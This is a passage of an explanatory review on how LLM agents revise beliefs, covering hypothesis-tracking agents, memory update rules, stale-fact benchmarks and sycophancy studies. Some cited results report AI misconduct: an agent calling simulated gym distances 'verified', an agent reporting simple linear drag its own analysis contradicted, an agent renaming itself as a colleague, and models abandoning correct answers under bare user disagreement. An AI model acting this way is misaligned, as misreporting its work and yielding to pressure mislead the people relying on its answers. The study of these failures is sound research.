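|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 57 | 41 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 78 | 21 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35 | 82 | 13 | 8 |

If every trace with a labelled contradiction falls into at least one of the last two columns, and none falls into both, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised in 64% of contradicted traces (41 of every 64), GPT-4o in 47%, and GPT-OSS-120B in 62%. If some traces fall into both columns, the shares are higher.

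These estimates are rough. An agent that responds to a contradiction by adding a rival hypothesis may be counted in neither column, which would make the true shares lower. Every arrow also needed a supporting quotation, so the labelling model probably missed many contradictions that the agent never mentioned. If the labels are right, though, the share of contradicted traces that contain a revision can't be below 26%, because contradicted traces can't outnumber all traces. The share of individual contradictions that led to a revision could be lower, since an agent that ignores five contradictions and responds to a sixth is counted as having revised.

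The 26% and 71% figures are also nearly the same finding. Agents never updated a hypothesis in 71% of traces, so they updated one in 29%, and nearly all of those traces count as revision after refutation. Either these agents seldom changed a hypothesis for any other reason, or the revision pattern is defined loosely enough to match almost any update.

A passage in the study's appendix gives rates of revision after refutation of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table gives 41% and 21%. The headline figure is consistent with the table, so the passage may describe an earlier round of labelling.

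The 68% figure needs similar care. A trace counts toward it if the agent leaves even one tool output unused, so an agent that collects more outputs has more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls and had the best results, yet it ignored evidence in more traces than either of the other two models. Some outputs, such as confirmation that a file was copied, also need no follow-up.

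### How far to trust the labels

Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the items and arrows in the graphs are mostly right, but little evidence about whether the model left arrows out. The main findings depend on these omissions, because ignored evidence and fixed beliefs are both defined by a missing arrow. The model had instructions to omit an arrow when in doubt. It also read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could easily have missed an agent returning to an old result much later.

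A second published trace shows another way that labelling can miss a revision. While setting up a molecular simulation, GPT-4o mistook the directory /potentials/SW for a file. Ríos-García and colleagues present this as a fixed belief, with six hypotheses and no updates. But by the last error in the excerpt, the agent's script pointed to /potentials/SW/Si.sw, apparently a file inside that directory. The agent seems to have corrected the path without saying so. The labelling model was supposed to use only what the text made explicit, so a silent correction like this one counts as no revision.

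Automatic labels can get the direction of a trend wrong. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) examines how often a model revises itself in its written reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. On a sample of 60 sentences, weighted to represent the whole, the main judging model's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% of sentences. Human annotators, who agreed their labels by discussion, found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. The judge had marked too many sentences as revisions in the text from before reinforcement learning. Labels from a second judge, gpt-oss-20b, were close to the human ones, with a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to have people check automatic labels for missed and invented revisions before comparing two agents.

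Ríos-García and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on labels, in which agents started partway through a task with the history of an earlier failed run. When agents started one or two steps before the end of that run, success fell to 12% or less in tasks that required testing hypotheses. It stayed at 40% or more in a more routine task, building a model to predict material properties. The researchers attribute the difference to anchoring on the earlier mistakes. However, the replay repeated every tool call, and each test in the ion task uses up some of a limited sample, so the agent may have had too little left to start again. Keeping the old observations but deleting the old reasoning would separate these explanations.

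### Newer models

All three models are well behind the best available by late 2026. GPT-OSS-120B does use extended thinking, so Science News wasn't quite right to report that agents built on such models had not yet been tested. But the model garbled its output in 41% of traces, which makes it a poor representative of them.

Takahara and Mizoguchi came closest to repeating this analysis. They applied similar labels to GPT-5.5's steps as it investigated which crystal structures a simulation method favours, and why. In three runs of an agent that planned, acted and replanned, 83% of the labelled steps were tests and none were belief updates. The agent occasionally replaced a hypothesis, but that had a separate label, so the lack of belief updates shows only that it never stated a changed degree of belief.

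*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) places agents in simulated universes where familiar physical laws may not hold. In one audited run, the agent's own analysis suggested that drag grew with roughly the 1.54th power of speed, but it reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. In another, the agent used the slow rotation of an orbit to reject the textbook exponent of 2 and arrived at about 2.30. Agents identified the right mechanism in 5 of 20 graded trials with unfamiliar laws. The researchers had attempted only 23 of the 60 planned trials, and only two graded trials used familiar laws, too few to compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar laws.

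### Reading runs that failed

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions that require searching the web or files. Claude read the whole trace of each run and recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. It also recorded whether anything in the trace contradicted that error before the end, and how the agents responded to the contradiction.

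In one record from a simulated software company, an agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is. It renames its chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else, and waits 81 turns for a reply. Two of the observations it receives contain evidence that something is wrong, but it acts on neither.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure.

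| What the agents did with the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on it | 7 |
| Acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| Had it in their input and never mentioned it | 41 |
| Other, presumably never saw it | 1 |

In one of the 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified, which is an example of accumulation. In 32 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already available when the agent made the error. Those agents should have read it before reaching a conclusion, which is a different failure from not revising one.

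The figure of 7 in 68, about 10%, isn't a revision rate, because agents that revise successfully tend not to fail and so drop out of the sample. Suppose contrary evidence arrives in 100 runs. The agent revises in 80 of them, and 5% of those fail for other reasons. It doesn't revise in the other 20, and 90% of those fail. That gives 4 failures with a revision and 18 without. A researcher who read only the failures would find revision in 4 of 22, or 18%, when the true rate is 80%.

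We can also apply the same arithmetic in reverse to the real counts, which are 7 failed runs in which the agent acted on the evidence and 61 in which it didn't. With these invented failure rates, those counts would imply that agents acted on the evidence in about 67% of all runs. If half of the runs in which agents acted on the evidence had failed, instead of 5%, the estimate would be about 17%. We can't tell from the failed runs alone which estimate is closer, so calculating a general rate also requires traces of successful runs.

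Wang and colleagues narrowed the sample further by recording an error only if it led to the final failure, which left out errors that the agents had repaired. They came across several of these while comparing their results with human labels. This selection also weakens their finding that no response ever fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. If a response had removed it in time, that error would usually not have caused the failure, and the record would describe a different one.

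The failures do clearly show how an agent can change its plan without revising the belief that caused the problem. In a typical case, an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but it kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

Two further problems affect the counts. Nobody has checked Claude's labels against human labels for the same questions, although in 52 of 88 runs Claude placed the error within one step of the step people had marked as decisive. In just over half of the 29 runs from one of the systems, Magentic-One, the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had produced. In the wider collection, such answers followed a crash caused by the model provider's content filter. An agent cut off in this way may have been about to use the evidence.

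Successful runs can also contain ignored evidence. *Position*, a 2026 paper on AI scientists that defend claims their own data contradict, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known quantity in particle physics. In eight, the agents used faulty reasoning to reach results that looked right, and the reasoning failed when conditions changed. A sample limited to runs with wrong final answers would miss these eight.

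### Making agents record their hypotheses

If an agent has to record its hypotheses and what changed them, nobody needs to reconstruct its beliefs afterwards. Takahara and Mizoguchi's Hypothesis Evolution Protocol has the agent enter each hypothesis in a registry with a probability and a reason. To change the probability, the agent must attach evidence, state whether it supports or refutes the hypothesis, and vouch for the quality of the result. It can declare a hypothesis supported only if the probability is at least 80%, and refuted only if it is at most 20%. The registry never deletes an entry, so a refuted hypothesis remains visible and is marked as refuted.

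In one run, evidence lowered the agent's probability for a hypothesis from 35% to 16%. The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A reader can look up the evidence and check whether it was that strong, which an ordinary trace rarely allows.

With the protocol, GPT-5.5 usually updated its beliefs after a piece of evidence (78% of the time), and it settled every hypothesis by the end of each run. Part of the difference from the planning agent's zero comes from the tools, because the tool for attaching evidence also prompts for a new probability, and the planning agent had no such tool. The individual histories are better evidence of revision. On a question about how atoms arrange themselves in certain crystals, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 50% and lowered it to 14% after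 testing. It then proposed a refined version at 58%, which fell to 18%.

No hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended below 50%. The agent may have reserved high probabilities for claims that deserved them, or it may not have tested its favoured hypotheses hard enough. The registry cannot rule out the second explanation, because the agent also judged the quality of its own evidence. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not measure whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions than planning alone. Weaker models used the protocol less well. In one run, GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

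Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, did measure accuracy. Their agent keeps several hypotheses at once, each written as a causal model: a diagram of which variables affect which, with equations that yield predictions. It works in a cycle:

1. It looks for the experiment on which the hypotheses disagree most.
2. It records what each hypothesis predicts, then runs the experiment.
3. It turns the errors into short rules about what a hypothesis must explain.
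4. It makes the smallest change to each model that satisfies these rules.
5. It checks every revised model against all the earlier results and discards any that no longer fit.

The last step guards against a revision that explains the newest result but no longer explains an older one. In one simulated world, the agent first proposed that a force weakened in proportion to distance. Its predictions were too high at middle distances, so it added a factor that made the force weaken faster. A later change corrected the predictions at very short range.

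On physics problems of this kind, the share that GPT-5.5 solved at the first attempt rose from 7.27% to 56.36%. The baseline may be too low, since *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which introduced these problems, reports 21.7% for the same model. The improvement is large in either case. Removing one part of the method at a time indicates where it comes from:

| Version | Score for explaining the law (%) |
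|---|---|
| Full method | 75.09 |
| Free rewriting of the models in place of structured revision | 70.73 |
| A single hypothesis | 63.27 |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48.18 |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.45 |
| Ordinary agent | 51.64 |

The agent benefited most from writing hypotheses precisely enough to make testable predictions and choosing experiments that could tell them apart, and least from the rules for revising. Perhaps it could revise reasonably well once a result clearly contradicted a specific prediction, and mainly struggled to reach that point. Zhao, Li and colleagues also found that their method reduced the agent's uncertainty faster, but an agent can become certain of the wrong thing, and they did not count how often the agent dropped a contradicted hypothesis.

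*Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026) reports how many decisions its agents revised. The agents investigate problems in computer-checked proofs and can run small diagnostic tests before deciding what to do. The paper counts a decision as revised only if the result of such a test changed it.

| Method, on proofs in the Lean language | Investigations | With a test | Decision revised | Revised, as a share of those with a test |
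|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple self-improvement | 1,840 | 273 | 16 | 5.9% |
| With diagnostic tests built in | 3,223 | 1,482 | 729 | 49.2% |

Revisions rose from 0.9% to 22.6% of all investigations. Part of that rise comes from more frequent testing, but each test was also far more likely to change the decision (last column). The 51% of tests that didn't change the decision aren't necessarily failures to revise, because many may have confirmed what the agent had already decided.

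## Agent memory: when adding facts is enough

An agent that helps someone for months can't reread everything it has seen, so its software stores facts in a memory and gives the model some of them with each question. If the memory holds two conflicting figures, the model has to resolve the conflict each time it answers a question about them, unless the software has already discarded one.

### Three rules for storing a new value

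Suppose the memory records, from the monitoring log, that the outage lasted 47 minutes. A month later, a colleague writes that she thinks it lasted only four minutes. The software could keep both values, keep only the latest (a rule called last-write-wins), or weigh them by the reliability of their sources.

Under the third rule, the memory holds a probability for each value and updates it with Bayes's rule. Suppose the log is right 95% of the time and the colleague's recollection 60%, and that 47 and four are the only candidates and equally likely at first. The log puts the odds of 47 minutes at 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The colleague's message multiplies those odds by 0.40/0.60, giving about 12.7 to 1.

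| Rule | What the memory holds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every value | 47 (log), four (message) | Left to the model that reads both |
| Keep the latest | Four | Four minutes |
| Weigh by reliability | 47 at 93%, four at 7% | 47 minutes |

If the log had arrived second, last-write-wins would have been right, and weighing the evidence would still have given 93%, because it ignores the order of arrival. Ignoring order is a weakness when facts change. If three messages place a customer in Boston and a later one says she has moved to Austin, all with 95% reliability, the odds still favour Boston by 361 to 1. Last-write-wins would record the move correctly, but a memory that weighs evidence needs some way to discount old evidence.

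### What LoCoMo rewards

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) compared these rules inside Nous, a memory that keeps a probability distribution for each attribute of each person or thing, such as someone's employer. Nous also logs its changes, so it can give the model both the most likely value and a list of the values it has observed. Singh removed one part of Nous at a time and asked 385 questions about three conversations from LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark of long chats between two people. A language model judged whether each answer had the right facts, and a stricter measure scored how much its wording overlapped with the reference answer's.

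| Version of Nous | Judge score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.62 | 36.77 |
| Last-write-wins instead of Bayesian updating | 72.46 | 36.27 |
| No list of observed values | 66.58 | 35.39 |

Replacing Bayesian updating did not hurt performance, but removing the list did, mostly on questions that combine facts from several sessions, where the judge score fell from 55.41 to 50.00. For example, answering what a friend has painted over the years requires every value, not just the most probable one.

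The two changes in judge score are about the same size but in opposite directions, so either could be partly due to chance. The lack of visible benefit from Bayesian updating is a firmer finding.

Singh's explanation is that LoCoMo rarely contains conflicting evidence. Most of its questions are about facts that somebody stated only once or whose values don't switch back and forth, so the newest value is usually right and there is little unreliable evidence to discount. An agent can therefore score well just by adding facts to its memory. Nous also treated every statement in this test as equally reliable, which made its Bayesian rule behave much like last-write-wins.

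Other researchers describe the same gap. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, notes that LoCoMo has no dedicated category for updates. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, ran the same memory systems on LoCoMo and on STALE, a benchmark in which later evidence undermines stored facts. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the systems:

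| Memory system | LoCoMo | STALE |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 56.7 | 6.2 |
| Zep | 55.3 | 4.0 |
| CUPMem | 50.8 | 51.7 |

Anyone choosing among the three by LoCoMo score would reject CUPMem, the only one that handles STALE. LoCoMo's scores are also questionable. Singh cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found that about 6.4% of the answer key had errors and that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

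### When sources conflict

Singh wrote 60 scenarios to test the case LoCoMo leaves out. In these scenarios, people make statements, some of them false, about a changing or disputed fact. A language model estimated each statement's reliability from its wording, so "I think" lowered the estimate and "confirmed" raised it. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each method ended with the current value.

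| Scenario | Weigh by reliability | Latest value | Most frequent value | Model reads every statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact, stray false claims | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable claims conflict | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Clear change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False claims sound confident, true ones hesitant | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

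Over the first four kinds, weighing averaged 100%, reading everything 90% and last-write-wins 67%. Singh built those four so that confident statements tend to be true. The perfect score therefore shows that the rule works when its reliability estimates are good, but not that real speakers hedge when they are wrong. In a simpler simulation without text, weighing scored 67.1 when every source had the same reliability, below last-write-wins at 73.5. It reached 100 once it had the true reliabilities, so the benefit came from knowing which sources to trust.

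Wording is also easy to fake. False claims that Singh phrased with authority got an average reliability of 0.96. Singh then capped each statement's reliability according to the channel it came through, and 50 false messages from a channel capped at 0.2 failed to shift a belief that rested on four trusted messages. But the cap also limits true corrections. When they arrived through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

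### Assessments that can only rise

Some systems are designed to accumulate facts. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes one for analysing programs that rely on outside components whose code is unavailable. Mitchell and Wang work through an example on paper but have not built the system.

A language model looks for evidence on claims such as "this parser is safe". Each claim has one grade for support and one for refutation, each rated none, weak or strong. After a new search, the system keeps the higher of the old and new grades for both support and refutation. Suppose the documentation weakly supports the claim, and a later search finds a security advisory about that version of the parser, which counts as strong refutation. A reader would now reject the claim, so the verdict can change even though the system has withdrawn nothing.

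The system keeps a queue of program parts to check, and a part re-enters the queue only when a claim connected to it is added or rises in grade. Each claim's grades can rise at most four times, twice for support and twice for refutation. The example has seven claims and adds no more, so it allows at most 28 rises. After that, nothing can re-enter the queue, and the analysis stops once the queue is empty. In the example, it stops after 12 checks. In general, for K claims whose grades can each rise H times, at most K + H × K events can send parts back to the queue, counting the creation of each claim as one event.

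The same rule prevents revision. Suppose the advisory turns out to concern a different version of the parser, and a new search finds no refutation. The system keeps the higher of "strong" and "none", so the refutation stays "strong", and any grade the system gave the whole program because of it also stays. In AGM terms, the system can expand but not contract. Letting grades fall freely would fix this but remove the guarantee, since two connected claims could keep raising and lowering each other's grades forever.

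Bounded replacement, one of two compromises Mitchell and Wang suggest, allows each program part a fixed number of downward moves, withdrawn claims and new claims. Each downward move allows at most four further rises, so if the example had a total limit of five downward moves, it could have at most 28 + 5 × 4 = 48 rises. Once the limit is reached, the next mistake can't be corrected.

The other compromise, epochal recomputation, lets the analysis run until its results stop changing. The system then resets the mistaken grades to "none", removes bad claims and starts another round. Grades only rise within a round, so each round ends, and a limit on the number of rounds ensures that the whole process ends. The reset has to cover every claim that relied on the mistaken one. Otherwise, the system would withdraw its finding against the parser but keep the finding against the program that depended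 on it.

### Benchmarks that test superseded facts

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that accumulating facts can do harm. The benchmark uses real facts that changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. Murshed compared two memories that each gave a model five statements to read, with the same statement first for all 468 test questions. One memory kept only the latest version of each fact. The other kept every version, so older versions could appear among the remaining four statements. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

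| What the memory kept | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Every version, no dates shown | 32.7 | 68.4 |
| Every version, dates shown | 98.3 | 95.7 |

The models had no sound way to tell which statement was current without dates, so their errors are weak evidence of how willing they were to revise. When the statements were dated, keeping all of them worked almost as well as keeping only the latest.

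Smaller models can give an outdated answer even when they are told which statements are newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026), models read four numbered statements with the instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact being asked about cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the outdated value. But many of the "updates" were false (one names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models may have been returning to what they learned in training.

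A memory system can also record that a fact has changed without the change affecting the agent's answer. Graphiti, one of the systems Murshed tested, marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of 179 changes, but its default search ignored the marks. Putting the valid facts first raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

STALE is harder because the new evidence never openly contradicts the old. A user who cycles to work mentions months later that he has broken his leg, and then asks for a commuting plan. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 such scenarios. The best model without a separate memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the questions right, and most memory systems scored under 10%. The strongest result was 68.0%, from the researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, running on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% by itself. (The 51.7% that Wang, Zhao and colleagues report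 for CUPMem comes from a reimplementation on a different model.)

CUPMem decides which old entries to retire when new evidence arrives, before anyone asks a question. Other systems rarely do this. LightMem, the best existing memory system tested, retrieved the relevant old entry in 60.5% of cases when the new evidence came in, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. CUPMem was worse at applying a change than at reporting it. It scored 91% when asked directly whether an old fact about the user still held, if the new evidence concerned the same attribute, but 32% when it had to use the change in a plan.

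When a fact is superseded, the conclusions drawn from it may also need to change. In one case from Wang, Zhao and colleagues, a customer corrects a delivery address after the agent has printed a label, estimated a Thursday arrival from the label's route and queued an email announcing it. The customer doesn't mention the email, but the agent now needs to cancel it. Across the 50 cases, Mem0 kept 44.1% of the conclusions that should have been withdrawn. The researchers' own system, StateGraph, which records which facts each conclusion rests on, kept 10.8%. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the gap may be smaller on other material.

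Agents sometimes answer questions about a changed fact wrongly because they failed to store the new fact, rather than because they failed to revise. Patel had GPT-5.4 keep short notes on conversations in which facts changed, without letting it reread the originals. It answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 92% when it could see the full conversations. When asked where Rachel had moved, it replied that it had no information about her, because its notes had lost the new fact.

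Deleting old values is also risky, because the software may misjudge which ones are old. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) compared deleting facts labelled as stale with keeping everything. When all the labels were right, deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points across three models. When half were wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Deleting a current fact by mistake did more damage than keeping a stale one. Keeping every fact but attaching the faulty labels also hurt accuracy, by up to 11.8 points on the one model tested this way. Storing a fact's date is safer than storing a judgment about whether the fact still holds, because the date records only when the fact arrived.

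## Changing an answer without good reason

An agent can wrongly drop a sound conclusion, just as a memory system can wrongly delete a current fact. Suppose a test has 100 cases like the outage, each with a log that contradicts the first report. An agent that drops its answer whenever anything new arrives would score 100%. In another 100 cases, where the new file is irrelevant or confirms the first report, the same agent would drop 100 correct answers.

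A high revision rate is therefore desirable only if the agent also keeps its answer when it should. Xu and colleagues test this in BeliefTrack with the Failed Stay and Failed Isolation rates, and several other experiments include cases where nothing should change.

### Belief-R: one premise that matters and one that doesn't

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built an early test of both kinds of case. Their dataset, Belief-R, adapts a task that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. One item starts with two premises:

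- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to finish.

It follows that she will study late in the library. The model then gets one of two further premises.

| Third premise | What it adds | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the library stays open, she will study late there. | A further condition | She may or may not study late |
| If she has textbooks to read, she will study late there. | A second reason | She will study late |

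She can't study in a closed library, whatever her reasons, and nobody has said that the library is open. Having textbooks to read only gives her another reason to go, so the first conclusion still holds.

The dataset has 1,074 questions where the model should give up its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. The main score is the average of the accuracies on the two groups. A model that always answers "may or may not" gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%. A model that never changes its answer also gets 50%.

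Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, and the best scored around 50%, no better than either fixed strategy. Most of the smaller models almost never updated. Larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo, updated more often, but those that did well on one group usually did badly on the other. Asking models to reason step by step barely helped. All the models tested are now several generations old.

Some apparent failures to revise may also be logically correct. The question is what "necessarily had to follow", and in classical logic adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion, so "she will study late" follows with or without the premise about the library. Human annotators supplied the expected answers, and they read that premise as people normally would. The second question also repeats the first two premises, so a model can answer it without considering its earlier answer. Belief-R therefore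 tests whether models interpret everyday conditionals as people do, at least as much as whether they revise their conclusions.

### AGM-Bench: what else changes

An agent can be right to change one belief and still wrongly drop others. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tests for this with 2,400 synthetic scenarios based on the formal conditions of AGM theory. The outage case illustrates the six basic conditions most clearly.

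| Postulate | What it requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new claim | The agent reads the log and still rejects 47 minutes |
| Consistency | Don't hold contradictory beliefs | It believes both four and 47 |
| Inclusion | Add nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new claim imply | It learns which server failed and decides, without further evidence, that a colleague caused it |
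| Vacuity | If the new claim contradicts nothing, add it and keep everything else | It learns which server failed and drops the start time |
| Extensionality | Treat equivalent claims alike | It accepts "47 minutes" but not "2,820 seconds" |
| Preservation | Keep unrelated beliefs | It accepts 47 minutes and forgets which customers were affected |

All seven models in the study usually satisfied Success and Consistency, but they systematically violated Inclusion, which AGM-Bench treats as a test of minimal change, and Preservation. The first result offers limited reassurance, because an agent that forgot everything except the newest claim would satisfy Success and Consistency every time.

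AGM theory gives little guidance on handling a second correction after the first. As *Belief Revision: A Critique* explains, a revision produces a new set of beliefs, but not a new ranking of how readily to give each one up, and the next revision needs that ranking. The computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl therefore proposed further postulates. Under one of them, if a second claim contradicts the first, the reasoner should end up with the same beliefs as if it had received only the second. If the log shows 47 minutes and a corrected log then shows 12, the agent should believe what it would have believed if it had seen only the corrected log.

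Under repeated revision, the models kept claims they should have retracted and retracted claims that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than the ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

AGM-Bench can't measure whether an agent can identify claims it should reject, because the Success postulate requires the agent to accept every new claim. That ability matters most when the only support for a claim is that someone asserted it.

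### Evidence and pressure

Language models tend to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, a failing that researchers call sycophancy. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separated it from justified revision. After a model had answered a question, they sent one of two kinds of message. The first only applied pressure, by suggesting a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?" The second supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. They then calculated two rates:

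yielding rate = right answers abandoned under pressure / all initially right answers

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all initially wrong answers

The table shows each model's average across four datasets, in percent. For the last column, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, beginning with "I think".

| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion |
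|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The Llama models corrected the most wrong answers, but they also changed about seven in ten right ones for no reason. Qwen3-8B corrected somewhat fewer and kept most of its right answers. A count of changed answers would miss this difference and make the Llama models look the most responsive to evidence. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) also found, across seven assistants, that a model that readily changes its answers isn't necessarily selective about when it does so.

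The reference notes always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have had a perfect updating rate. The two rates together show whether an agent changes its answer in response to assertions alone, but not whether it is misled by bad evidence.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, using pairs of better and worse replies. After the training, the two Llama models and Gemma yielded less often on all four datasets, but they also updated less often in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding rate fell by 32.9 percentage points, and its rate of updating on reference notes fell by 53.7 points. Qwen3-8B, which seldom yielded before the training, yielded more after it. Training models both to resist pressure and to update on evidence reduced the conflict but did not remove it. The researchers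 also found that many of the same internal components drive both yielding and updating, which may be why it is hard to suppress one without weakening the other.

The wording of an objection greatly affects how models respond. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) compared objections that named an alternative answer with otherwise matching ones that didn't. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that gave that answer by 14 to 50 percentage points, no doubt partly because it supplied a specific answer to switch to. The rate at which models change their answers after "are you sure?" is therefore not comparable with the rate after "I think it's 12 minutes, are you sure?"

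Some objections are made to look like evidence. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested models with rebuttals that ranged from a plain objection to one with an invented citation. Plain objections produced the most changes from wrong to right, while invented citations produced the most from right to wrong. It is partly excusable for a model to accept a citation it can't look up, but an agent with a search tool should check it.

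Even an objection that gives no reason can be weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because people object more often when something is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that users object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.10/0.30, or one third. An agent that was 90% sure should drop to 75% (from odds of 9:1 to 3:1) and keep its answer, while one that was 60% sure should drop to 33% (from 1.5:1 to 0.5:1) and reconsider. In most experiments, the researchers object to right and wrong answers alike, so the objection carries no information, but the model cannot detect this.

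### When the user only disagrees

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) is the most thorough study of bare disagreement, with about 760,000 replayed conversations and 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer already in the conversation (usually the model's own), one line from the user, and a request to answer again. A matching control left out only the user's line. The effect of the line is the difference in how often the model switched answers with and without it.

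The control is necessary because models also change their answers when nobody objects. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in up to 26% of cases. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed those changes to the user's objection.

The user's line either stated the opposite view or questioned the answer without proposing another. The two kinds of line affected different models on 240 short stories that called for a moral verdict. The table shows how much more often each model switched its verdict than in the control, in percentage points.

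| Model | User states the opposite view | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the ranking by resistance to stated opinions had almost no relation to the ranking by resistance to questions that express doubt (an average correlation of −0.01). A model chosen for the first kind of resistance could therefore still change its answer easily when a question expresses doubt. The two rankings agreed better when the models had to answer yes or no, but in that format pressure also pushed the models towards the word "no", whichever verdict it stood for.

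Huang and Zhang had asked for each verdict 21 times beforehand to find out how settled it was. Pressure had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's verdicts were divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. Some of that yielding may be reasonable, as with the agent that was only 60% sure. But stories with unanimous verdicts still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions swayed most. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged all 21 times that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, then called it wrong after the user voiced a fairly confident opinion.

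Moral verdicts have no answer key, so the researchers also used arithmetic, where they could tell whether a model had corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one. Under four of six polite objections, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies that contained written calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%. About nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. The objections contained no new facts but prompted the model to check its work. Claude Haiku 4.5, faced with an opposing opinion, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one replay, it had worked through a 54-round calculation and reached the right answer. After the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a wrong answer. Counting only changed answers would miss this difference between the two models.

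*Not One Belief* (2026) found that on short factual questions, challenges that gave no new information made models abandon right answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. Such challenges may help only when the model can recompute its answer, as with a sum, because it can't work out a fact it never learned.

Nine of Huang and Zhang's models ran with little or no extended thinking, which agents normally use. But more thinking doesn't necessarily stop a model from abandoning a correct answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), strong reasoning models most often failed by keeping their written reasoning correct through eight rounds of pushback while switching their final answer to a wrong option. In the outage case, an agent that did this would correctly work out 47 minutes and then report whatever figure the user preferred.

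### How one model can both cling and yield

The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues shows how the same model can be both too stubborn and too deferential. Gemma 3 12B answered a two-option question and then received advice, with its first choice either visible or hidden. The researchers could measure the model's confidence in its first choice and then hide that choice from it, which is impossible with a person who remembers answering.

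The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's final confidence in its first choice and the confidence Bayes's rule would give. A positive number means the model was overconfident.

| Advice | First choice hidden | First choice visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

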